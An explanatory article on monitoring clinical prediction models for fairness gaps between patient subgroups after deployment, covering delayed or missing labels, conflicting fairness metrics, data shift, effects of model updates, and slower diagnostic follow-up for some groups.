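# Monitoring the fairness of medical AI after deployment when ground-truth labels are delayed or missing

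## What does it mean to monitor a medical AI model for fairness?

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate whether a patient has a disease or will soon come to harm. Some models analyze images such as chest X-rays. Others compute a risk score from the electronic health record, which contains a patient's measurements, test results, medicines and notes. Developers test a model before release, but patients, equipment and treatments keep changing, so the hospital has to keep checking the model while staff use it. Monitoring for fairness means checking the model separately for subgroups of patients who share an attribute such as sex, race, age, language or hospital site. Separate checks are necessary because an average across all patients can hide a decline in one subgroup (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital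 Health*).

The check depends on labels. A label, or ground truth, is the accepted answer that a prediction is checked against, such as a biopsy result or whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. Until someone records the label, the hospital cannot tell whether the prediction was right.

### From score to label

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe a hypothetical warning system for dangerously low blood pressure, similar to a product already on sale. The software uses a patient's heart rate and mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) to forecast that pressure over the next 15 minutes. If the forecast falls below 65 mmHg, the software alerts the clinician, and staff may then give fluids or drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The label is available after 15 minutes and is whether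 the bedside monitor recorded a low reading in that time.

If a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will drop, clinicians give fluids, and the pressure never drops, the record doesn't show whether the prediction was wrong or the fluids worked. A treatment that is prompted by a prediction and changes the predicted outcome is called an interfering medical intervention.

Few labels arrive within minutes. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation, where labels typically took one day to eight weeks to arrive.

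| What the model predicts | How the output reaches staff | Label | Typical label delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of hospital inpatients | Risk score, plus an escalation list that the ward team reviews | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Real-time alert that staff acknowledge or override | Clinical diagnosis of sepsis | 3–14 days |
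| Diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | Output on view during the diagnostic review, with no alert | Confirmed diagnosis | 2–8 weeks |
| Adverse outcome, from CT or MR scans | Risk estimate in the radiologist's reporting software | Adverse outcome within 30 days | 7–30 days |

The label delay is the time between a prediction and the recording of its label. Part of it comes from the follow-up window, the period that must pass before anyone can rule out the outcome. If a model predicts death within 30 days, a patient who dies on day 3 can have a label that day, while a patient who survives has none until day 30.

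### Four measures and their gaps

A hypothetical model assigns each patient a predicted risk of 5%, 20% or 60% and alerts staff when the risk is 20% or above. The table shows counts for 1,000 patients in each of two subgroups after all labels have arrived.

| Predicted risk | Alert? | Group 1: patients | Group 1: had the condition | Group 2: patients | Group 2: had the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
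| 60% | Yes | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 20% | Yes | 300 | 60 | 150 | 30 |
| 5% | No | 600 | 30 | 800 | 40 |
| All | | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 100 |

Four measures can be calculated from these counts. For each measure, the performance gap is the difference between its values in the two subgroups. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) write this gap as Δ = M₀ − M₁, where M is the measure the auditor has chosen.

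| Measure | Definition | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | Share of patients with the condition whom the model flags | 120 of 150 = 80% | 60 of 100 = 60% | 20 points |
| False positive rate | Share of patients without the condition whom the model flags | 280 of 850 = 33% | 140 of 900 = 16% | 17 points |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have the condition | 120 of 400 = 30% | 60 of 200 = 30% | 0 |
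| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed rates | 5%, 20% and 60%, as predicted | 5%, 20% and 60%, as predicted | 0 |

The true positive rate matters most when the concern is missed disease. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* applies it to UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in children, where a child who has an infection should have the same chance of a high-risk result regardless of race. The false positive rate measures how often the model flags patients who don't have the disease. These false alarms lead to needless tests, and *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) adds that too many of them can lead clinicians to ignore real warnings. Positive predictive value is the probability that an alert is right, which is what a doctor wants to know on seeing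 one.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. Of 100 people with a predicted diabetes risk of 20%, about 20 should develop diabetes, and this should hold in every subgroup. As an example of poor calibration, Chakradeo and colleagues cite the Framingham Offspring Risk Score for type 2 diabetes, which overestimated risk for non-Hispanic White patients and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black patients. A model can rank sicker patients above healthier ones and still be badly calibrated. Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened within months of deployment in two systems whose ranking performance had barely changed.

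A gap of zero has different names depending on the metric. Equal true positive rates are called "equal opportunity", equal true and false positive rates together are "equalized odds", and equal positive predictive values are "predictive parity". Researchers use these terms loosely, and Chakradeo and colleagues sensibly advise readers to check which quantity a study compares instead of relying on the name.

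### Why the measures disagree

Which group the invented model serves worse depends on the measure. Group 2 has the worse true positive rate, because the model misses 40% of its patients with the condition, against 20% in Group 1. Group 1 has the worse false positive rate, with alerts for a third of its patients without the condition, against a sixth in Group 2. Positive predictive value and calibration are the same in both groups, but positive predictive value can differ between groups even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If 50 of Group 2's patients were moved from the 20% row to the 60% row, with outcomes to match, the model would stay perfectly calibrated and Group 2's positive predictive value would rise to 40%. That would be higher than Group 1's, though Group 2's true positive rate would still be lower, at 67% against 80%.

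The best-known dispute of this kind arose outside medicine, over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-risk scores were equally likely to be correct for Black and White defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that one followed from the other.

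The argument takes a few lines. Let *p* be the share of a group with the condition, TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, and PPV the positive predictive value. Flagged patients with the condition make up *p* × TPR of the group, and flagged patients without it make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. The ratio of false alarms to true cases among flagged patients is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives

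FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates have to differ. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states this rule for groups with unequal disease rates. In the COMPAS data, *p* was the reoffending rate, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. In the invented table, *p* is 15% for Group 1 and 10% for Group 2. If the developers raised Group 2's TPR to 80%, the same as Group 1's, and kept its PPV at 30%, its false positive rate would be 21%, compared with 33% for Group 1.

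Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any alert threshold. They considered three criteria: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the condition, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal disease rates or the model predicts perfectly. Suppose that in both groups the average score is *x* for patients with the condition and *y* for patients without it. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its disease rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Two different values of *p* can satisfy this equation only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the model predicts perfectly. Even meeting all three criteria approximately requires nearly equal disease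 rates or nearly perfect predictions.

This conflict remains even with better modelling. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider the best possible model, one that returns the true risk given all its inputs, including the patient's subgroup. This model is calibrated in each subgroup, but its true and false positive rates will generally differ wherever the subgroups differ in disease rate or in their mix of patients. A gap in these rates may therefore come from a model that fits one subgroup badly or from a real difference between the patients, so the gap alone does not prove unfairness. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the comparison so that it is between similar patients. A change in a gap over time, known as fairness drift, should be interpreted with the same care.

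Somebody still has to decide which gaps matter. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, measures all the common criteria, reports the trade-offs between them, and leaves the hospital to decide which violations are clinically unacceptable. That seems the right division of labour. The true positive rate should weigh most when a missed case can kill and a false alarm leads only to one blood test, but false alarms deserve more attention when an alert leads to a risky procedure.

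### What the share flagged cannot show

The share of each group that the model flags is much easier to calculate because it requires no labels. On the day of the predictions, the hospital can calculate that the model flags 40% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. Equality on this measure is called demographic or statistical parity. Nine of the 35 studies in the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* used measures of this type.

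*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) rejects comparing the shares of patients flagged when disease prevalence differs between groups, because the shares ought to differ too. A worse problem for monitoring is that the share flagged can stay the same while the model misses more patients. In group 2, the model flagged 200 patients, of whom 60 had the condition, and missed 40 others who had it. If only 30 of the flagged patients had the condition and the model missed 70, the true positive rate would halve from 60% to 30%, but the share flagged would still be 20%. Nobody can count the missed patients without knowing who has the condition.

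Measures that use labels also differ in which patients' labels they require. Positive predictive value requires labels only for flagged patients, whom clinicians are likely to examine anyway. The true positive rate also requires labels for unflagged patients, or at least a sample of them. Calibration requires labels for patients at every level of predicted risk.

### Four problems with labels

A label can be late, missing, wrong, or a stand-in for the one the hospital wanted.

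Delayed labels eventually arrive, but the wait can be long. Feng and colleagues give the example of a secondary cancer, which may appear only after long follow-up. In the meantime, a blank in the record could mean that the outcome has not happened, that it has happened but nobody has entered it yet, or that nobody will ever enter it.

A label is missing if it never arrives, which can happen because the patient moves away or has no confirmatory test, or because the hospital cannot afford to have experts review every case. Gao and Gronsbell report that an annotator needs 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image, and that labelling one discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often requires several experienced clinicians. A hospital might therefore label only a random sample. The other labels are then missing completely at random, meaning that whether a label is missing is unrelated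 to the patient, the prediction or the outcome. In routine care, labels are seldom missing completely at random, because doctors order tests for the patients they are worried about.

Some recorded labels are wrong. Diagnosing delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care, is partly a matter of judgement, so two assessors may disagree about the same patient. Assessors who have seen the model's prediction may also lean towards it, and Feng and colleagues describe a project that hid the predictions from its assessors for this reason. Wrong labels distort a fairness check most when they are more common in one group than another. If doctors failed to diagnose 20 of the 40 patients the model missed in Group 2, and the record listed those 20 as free of the condition, the group's true positive rate would appear to be 60 of 80, or 75%. The gap with Group 1 would then appear to be 5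 percentage points instead of 20.

A surrogate label is a quicker or cheaper substitute for the true one. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, Feng and colleagues suggest tracking how well it predicts 5-day survival, as an early warning. Dolin and colleagues list billing codes, laboratory results, and 30-day readmission (in place of 90-day readmission) as possible surrogates, but warn that these can be noisy and degrade over time. A surrogate may also relate to the truth differently in different subgroups. Gao and Gronsbell describe the standard example, a commercial system that guided care for millions of American patients and predicted health costs as a proxy for health needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients because they had less access to care, so the system picked too few of them for extra help. An audit that used recorded costs as the label would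 have had the same bias.

### Three ways the data can shift

A model's performance often changes after deployment because the data change. Here, *X* is the model's input and *Y* is the label. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift, as do Guan, Bates and Zhou in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025).

In covariate shift, the mix of patients, P(*X*), changes, but patients with the same characteristics keep the same risk, P(*Y*|*X*). Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. The same idea can describe a difference between subgroups at a single moment. In the invented table, a score of 20% means the same risk in Groups 1 and 2, but more of Group 1's patients have that score. Covariate shift in one subgroup can therefore open a gap in true positive rates even when every predicted risk is still accurate.

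Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(*Y*), while patients with the condition and patients without it each look the same as before. Winter influenza is the usual example. True and false positive rates stay the same, because each is calculated only among patients with the same label, but positive predictive value and calibration change. If the condition became twice as common in Group 2, rising from 10% to 20%, the positive predictive value there would rise from 30% to 49% with no change to the model, creating a new 19-point gap with Group 1. The predicted risks would also be too low. Guan and colleagues describe the same effect between hospitals, where a model from a site with a 10% sepsis rate may underpredict at a site with a 20% rate.

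Concept drift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome. For example, a new guideline may assign a different diagnosis to the same findings, or a new variant of a virus may change which symptoms lead to severe illness. If only this relationship changes, the distribution of inputs in each group stays the same, and so does the share of each group that an unchanged model flags. Detecting the drift then requires labels recorded after the change.

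## Do gaps between patient groups change after deployment?

Gaps can widen, narrow or stay the same as a model ages, and updating the model can change them again. The most detailed evidence comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which studied 1,739,666 operations in the US veterans' health system between 2013 and 2023. The researchers built their own models from stored records, and no clinician used the predictions. The models followed the design of a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons publishes for surgeons and patients.

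### Ten years of surgical risk predictions

Davis and colleagues trained separate random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained and first tested the models on operations from 2013, and left race and ethnicity out of the inputs. In that first test, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.88 for death, 0.76 for readmission and 0.85 for pneumonia. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

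They then applied the models to operations from 2014 to 2023 and measured performance every quarter, comparing women with men and Black patients with White patients. One version of each model stayed as it was in 2013. A program tracked the other version's calibration across the whole population. When calibration worsened, the program either kept the model as it was or recalibrated it on recent cases, favoring small corrections. Over the ten years, it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

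With one alert threshold for all patients, the true positive rate was already lower for women than for men in 2013, by 18 points for pneumonia and 14 points for readmission. Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, was 9 to 13 points higher for women, who had fewer complications. The table shows how some of these gaps changed after 2013.

| Model and groups | Without updates | With updates |
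|---|---|---|
| Readmission, Black and White patients | Overall performance declined, but the gaps in accuracy and calibration stayed about the same | Performance recovered and the gaps did not change |
| Pneumonia, Black and White patients | Accuracy fell faster for Black patients, and the gap widened | Accuracy improved in both groups, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, women and men | Accuracy gap widened | Gap returned to near its initial size |
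| Mortality, women and men | Accuracy gap widened | Gap widened less |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Accuracy gap widened | No detectable effect on the gap |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Calibration gap narrowed | Gap stayed near its initial size |

The last two rows describe the same pneumonia model and the same patients, but whether the model became more or less fair to women and men depends on the measure. The calibration gap narrowed only because calibration got worse for men while it held steady for women, so neither group benefited. In their discussion, Davis and colleagues write that updating eased the widening accuracy gap in this model, but they found no effect in their statistical test (P = .73 or higher).

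Pneumonia followed only about 2% of operations, so the model's accuracy depended almost entirely on how many pneumonia-free patients it left unflagged. The widening accuracy gap between Black and White patients therefore reflects a growing difference in false alarms, and a hospital can learn little from it about missed pneumonias.

Changing complication rates cannot be the whole explanation. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers label shift within each group, where the disease becomes more or less common but an unchanged model keeps the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). The share of the group that the model flags, TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*), still changes with the disease rate *p*. In the veterans' data, the original models' false positive rates changed for both women and men, so something else must have shifted too, such as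 the mix of patients or how staff recorded their conditions.

Davis and colleagues measured these gaps in hindsight, with the 30-day outcomes already on file. They excluded operations from the last three months of 2023 so that every remaining patient had a full follow-up window. A hospital monitoring a live model has to wait for outcomes, and its own alerts may change them. Some groups were also too small to study well, even in a national dataset. Patients who were neither Black nor White were too few to analyze by quarter. Women accounted for 9% of operations, and so few of them died that the 95% confidence interval for the initial gap in the mortality model's true positive rate ran from 22.5 points against women to 21.5 points in their favor. Davis and colleagues also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold of .01,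 and they call the study exploratory.

### Why one update can help, miss or harm a group

Each recalibration in the veterans' study applied one formula to all patients. In its simpler forms, a recalibration turns the old risk *p* into a new risk *p*′ by

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*),

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *a* and *b* come from recent cases. As long as *b* is positive, patients stay in the same order. Recalibration therefore cannot help a group whose sicker patients the model fails to rank above its healthier ones, and a gap that comes from poor ranking can survive any number of updates. What recalibration does change is who crosses the alert threshold.

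The invented model from the previous section, which alerts staff at a risk of 20%, shows how this can shrink a gap. Suppose every patient's true risk falls by a fifth in both groups. Patients with a score of 20% now have a true risk of 16%, so an update that corrects their scores moves them below the threshold.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the update | 67% | 82% | 14 points |
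| Accuracy after the update | 88% | 92% | 4 points |
| True positive rate before the update | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| True positive rate after the update | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

Both gaps between the groups shrink, but the model misses a larger share of the patients who have the condition. That share rises from 20% to 60% in Group 1 and from 40% to 70% in Group 2.

 

The readmission model changed in a similar way. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Updating the model restored its accuracy and narrowed the accuracy gap between women and men, but the true positive rate dropped below its 2013 level. An update that raises everyone's predicted risk has the opposite effect and can widen both gaps.

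Group size also matters. The program fitted *a* and *b* to everyone's errors together, and 91% of the operations were on men, so the correction mostly followed the men's errors. Davis and colleagues think this is probably why updating improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, which brought back a gap that had been closing. The program also reacted only to calibration in the whole population. A gap in false alarms could grow without triggering an update, and no step checked whether an update helped both groups.

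Unlike recalibration, retraining can change how the model ranks patients. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) simulated retraining in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using the records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model classified weeks by whether a patient had more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar. They split the records into six periods and compared four policies. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points.

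| Policy | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Caregiver's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Retrain on the latest period only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Retrain on a random sample of past data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Retrain on all past data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Compared with never retraining, retraining on all past data or on a sample of it gave smaller gaps for all four attributes. Retraining on only the latest period usually gave larger gaps than those two approaches, though it gave the smallest gap for sex. These averages come from few patients, with 99 to 181 in each of the four datasets and roughly 17 to 30 in each period. The average AUC never rose above 0.65.

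An update can also put a new group at a disadvantage. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used 78,475 past emergency department visits to simulate adding laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission. Three hours after arrival, 17% of patients had no results yet. The researchers compared the new model with one retrained on the old inputs. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. The new model flagged 38.4% of all admitted patients, compared with 35.9% for the model using the old inputs. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, the new model flagged only 4.2%, compared with 18.8%.

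Much of this loss arose because the model had learned that untested patients are usually less ill. That is true on average, and the new model's predicted risks for untested patients were better calibrated. But it ranked patients within the untested group no better than before, so the sick ones moved down the overall ranking with the rest. A simulation at a second hospital gave nearly the same result, 4.9% against 22.6%. Black patients were the least likely to have early results at both hospitals, and at the second one the share of untested, admitted Black patients whom the model caught fell from 14.9% to 1.6%. Setting a separate alert threshold for untested patients brought the first hospital's figure back to 18.7% and barely changed the overall catch rate. The rate for Black patients there only recovered to 11.7%, against 14.2% with ordinary retraining.

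A hospital can check whether an update reduced a gap by running the old and new models on the same labelled patients. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, show how this comparison can mislead. They subtract the size of the old model's gap from the size of the new one's, |*g*_new| − |*g*_old|, and average the result over reporting periods. Sampling error can put an estimated gap above or below the true one, but taking the absolute value removes any minus sign, so when the true gap is zero, its estimated size is above zero on average.

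In Ceross and Zhu's example, the old model has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the new one has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the update added a gap of 5 points. With 500 patients in one group and 2,000 in the other, chance variation makes the old model appear to have a gap of 2 points on average, so the estimated increase is only about 3. Averaging ten such periods makes the estimate steadier but no closer to 5. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's own rate, since a gap can shrink because the better-served group's rate has got worse.

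### Gaps that the usual groupings miss

A hospital that compares its model's performance only by sex, age and race may miss the patients for whom it performs worst. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for such patients in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, using a model that detects an enlarged heart. On the 22,281 test images, the model's accuracy was 88% for men and 87% for women.

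They then had an algorithm form its own groups. The algorithm described each image with features from a general-purpose image model, added the heart model's prediction, and clustered similar images. Forming the groups required no labels, which makes the method attractive when labels are late, but measuring performance within each group still required them.

| | 15 discovered groups | Groups from recorded attributes |
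|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61–92% | 80–94% |
| True positive rate | 10–98% | 39–60% |

In one discovered group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. Another group contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with the condition and on those without it) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 images with pacemaker annotations. Other groups had no recognizable common feature, so a specialist would have to look through the images for one.

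The wide ranges in the table are partly due to the clustering method, which uses the heart model's own predictions. One group consisted mostly of images that the model had called positive. In that group, the model's true positive rate was 98%, but it also wrongly flagged 98% of patients without the condition. Any group selected for high scores would have similarly high rates of both. The groups defined by build or by pacemakers are more useful to a hospital because staff can recognize those patients and check the model's output for them.

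Gaps between groups can also go unnoticed in rare diseases. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested chest X-ray models on two datasets and counted missed cases of the rarest findings. In the smaller dataset, VinDr-CXR, a standard model missed 67% of these cases overall and 82% in the worst-served age group. In the larger one, MIMIC-CXR, it missed 86% overall and 96% in the worst-served racial group.

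The alert threshold accounted for part of the problem. Lowering one model's thresholds for rare findings, without changing its scores, cut the share of those findings it missed from 47% to 27% in VinDr-CXR and from 87% to 74% in MIMIC-CXR. Alerts rose from 5 to 39 per 100 studies in VinDr-CXR and from 6 to 19 in MIMIC-CXR. The VinDr-CXR figures are rough because its test set had only 56 positive cases of rare findings, with as few as three for some findings. Age was missing for 69% of the test images, so even an ordinary comparison by age left out most patients.

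Combining two attributes can reveal a gap that neither shows fully. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes positive predictive value across true positive rates, was 0.61 overall, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. This measure tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, and 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. The AUC, which does not depend on the death rate, differed much less, at 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 overall.

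### Evidence from models in use

All the results so far come from stored records or simulations. *KAISEN* notes that most audits examine a model at one point in time, and that few studies apply change-detection methods to the fairness of clinical AI. Studies of live models exist, but they mostly leave open whether gaps between patient groups change.

In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) checked the stored real-time predictions of two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A readmission model stayed well calibrated for most of four years. The performance of a suicide risk model changed abruptly in February 2021, when the hospital extended it to a much broader population. Staff had typically needed to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case, but after the extension they needed to screen 136. Among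 patients like those the model had originally covered, the number stayed at about 22. The paper described fairness drift as an open problem but gave no results by demographic group.

CHARTwatch, a system that predicts death or transfer to intensive care, ran on the general medicine wards of a large academic hospital from late 2020. According to HealthManagement.org's summary (*Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*), Colacci and colleagues (2025) found similar true positive rates across age, sex, homelessness and neighborhood groups, but more false alarms among the oldest patients. The evaluation compared care before and after the launch but did not track these gaps over time. The researchers lacked reliable data on race and language, so they used neighborhood measures as a partial substitute.

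Small samples make even a large gap hard to interpret. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) reports that a real-time warning model in a pediatric intensive care unit detected 83% of critical deteriorations in White patients and 57% in Black patients. The paper calls the model fair because the difference was not statistically significant (P = .07). But the confidence interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data are consistent with either a very large gap or a small one.

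## Why do some patients' labels arrive late or never?

For a prediction to get its label, the patient may have to come back, a clinician has to order a test, a specialist has to read it, and the result has to reach a record the hospital can search. Each step takes time, and any of them may never happen. If steps are missed more often in one group than another, the patients with labels no longer represent all the patients the model was used on.

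### What has to happen before a label exists

| Prediction | Event that settles the label | Who records it | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis during a hospital stay | Test results that meet a formal definition, or a clinician's diagnosis | Laboratory, treating clinicians | Hours to two weeks |
| Readmission within 30 days | A new admission, or 30 days without one | Whichever hospital admits the patient | Up to 30 days |
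| Cancer, after an abnormal mammogram | Biopsy, or further examination that rules cancer out | Pathologist, radiologist or clinician | Median of four to nine weeks, depending on the group |
| Cancer that screening missed | Diagnosis before the next screening round, or none by then | Diagnosing hospital, then a cancer registry | Up to two years |
| Breast cancer within five years | Diagnosis, or five years without one | Diagnosing hospital, then a cancer registry | Up to five years |

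A sepsis label can be available within hours. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) counts patients as positive if they meet Sepsis-3, a standard definition, between 3 and 11 hours after the first measurement on their chart. Patients count as negative only if they never develop sepsis during the stay, so that label isn't available until discharge. Clinicians' diagnoses can take longer, typically up to two weeks in Kopanitsa's study. Sepsis-3 also depends on laboratory tests such as blood cultures, so an untested patient is negative by definition, and nothing in the data marks the label as missing.

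A computer can find readmissions in the admissions record, but the resulting label can be imprecise or incomplete. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) used a label that did not separate planned from unplanned readmissions, so a return for scheduled surgery counted the same as an emergency. MIMIC-IV is a widely used research database of records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. A label built from one hospital's records also misses patients who are readmitted to a different hospital.

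In breast screening, how soon a label arrives depends on what the radiologist finds. A biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a suspicious finding is cancer, but when the radiologist finds nothing, the only sign of a mistake may be a cancer that appears later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

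That paper reports the final results of MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The researchers had already shown that screening detected 29% more cancers with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that they could assess the missed cancers only once enough time had passed, and that the last participants completed two years of follow-up by December 2025. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. According to RACGP, Australia's college of general practitioners, screening caught 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other group. Nobody could have calculated those percentages earlier, because at first the only known cancers were those that screening had found.

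Some risk scores cover longer periods. The Gail model uses seven variables, including age and family history, to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years and over her lifetime. *Disparities in Breast Cancer Care* (Wilkerson, Gentle and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model significantly underestimates the risk for Black women and that two versions of it gave almost double the true risk for Asian women. A hospital would need at least five years to discover such errors in the five-year score if it relied on its own new patients.

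### What expert labelling costs

Sometimes the information needed for a label is already in an image or a clinician's notes, but an expert has to read them. Gao and Gronsbell report that labeling a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes, so 1,000 images would take one annotator between 33 and 250 hours. A discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes, so 1,000 could take 167 hours. Crowdworkers can label everyday photographs much faster, at two per second, or 1,000 in under nine minutes.

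Fairness checks require more reading because each subgroup needs enough patients with the condition. If 10% of patients have it, a random sample of 1,000 images contains only about 100 cases, and the true positive rate is calculated only from those. Collecting 100 cases in each of five subgroups would take about 5,000 images, or 167 to 1,250 hours of reading.

A hospital can reduce the work of labeling by having software propose the labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports. Local staff can then inspect the cases where these diagnoses disagree with the imaging model's predictions. Staff can easily overlook errors in these surrogate labels when the labels agree with the predictions.

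### Slower follow-up for some groups

The delay between an abnormal mammogram and a diagnosis can differ greatly between groups. Ramirez, Pérez-Stable and colleagues (2013), in *Time to definitive diagnosis of breast cancer*, reviewed the charts of 186 Latina and 74 non-Hispanic White women at clinics in six US cities. Half of the White women had a definitive diagnosis within 27 days, compared with 60 days for half of the Latina women. Reaching 80% took 71 days for White women and 226 days for Latina women. These diagnoses include findings that a woman did not have cancer, which a monitoring team also needs as labels.

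White women reached a diagnosis at 1.59 times the rate of Latina women (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.31), after adjustment for clinic site and mammogram grade. The study is old and small, and two of its six sites, with 70 of the 186 Latina women, contributed no White women for comparison.

Where women go for screening may explain much of the difference. *Mammography facilities serving vulnerable women have longer follow‐up times* (Karliner, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) followed 17,750 mammograms that radiologists had graded suspicious enough for a biopsy. They came from eight facilities in and near San Francisco between 2005 and 2011. The researchers split the facilities into a faster and a slower half by how many women had a biopsy within 30 days.

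| Time since mammogram | Biopsy on record, four faster facilities | Biopsy on record, four slower facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 82% | 62% |
| 60 days | 87% | 79% |
| 90 days | 88% | 84% |
| 120 days | 89% | 85% |
| 12 months | 90% | 88% |

The researchers sorted the facilities by their results at 30 days, so some gap at that point was inevitable. More importantly, three of the four slower facilities had an unusually high share of minority patients, and two of those three also had unusually high shares of women with little schooling or limited English. None of the faster facilities did. At the slower facilities, the next biopsy appointment was 7.5 days away on average, compared with 1.8 days at the faster ones. All four faster facilities contacted women directly about a suspicious result, in addition to sending the legally required letter, but only two of the slower ones did.

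At the faster facilities, the share of women who had a biopsy within 30 days did not differ by race. At the slower ones, 53% of Black women had a biopsy within 30 days, compared with 60% of Chinese women and 64% of both Latina and White women.

Most of the difference between the facilities was gone by 90 days, so a hospital network that waited three months would have much more balanced labels than one that waited a month. The early labels also came disproportionately from facilities where a smaller share of suspicious mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis within a year (16% at the faster facilities, compared with 24% at the slower ones).

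Delays can also depend on whether a patient's primary care doctor works at the hospital where the patient is being tested. Kumar, Banco and colleagues (2020), in *Time to diagnostic resolution after an uncertain screening mammogram*, studied 368 patients at Tufts Medical Center in Boston whose mammograms called for more tests. Among patients who got a final answer, the median wait was 34 days for Chinese patients and 24 days for everyone else. Chinese patients whose primary care doctor worked at the hospital got an answer at 1.85 times the rate of those whose doctor worked elsewhere. For other patients, the doctor's location made no clear difference.

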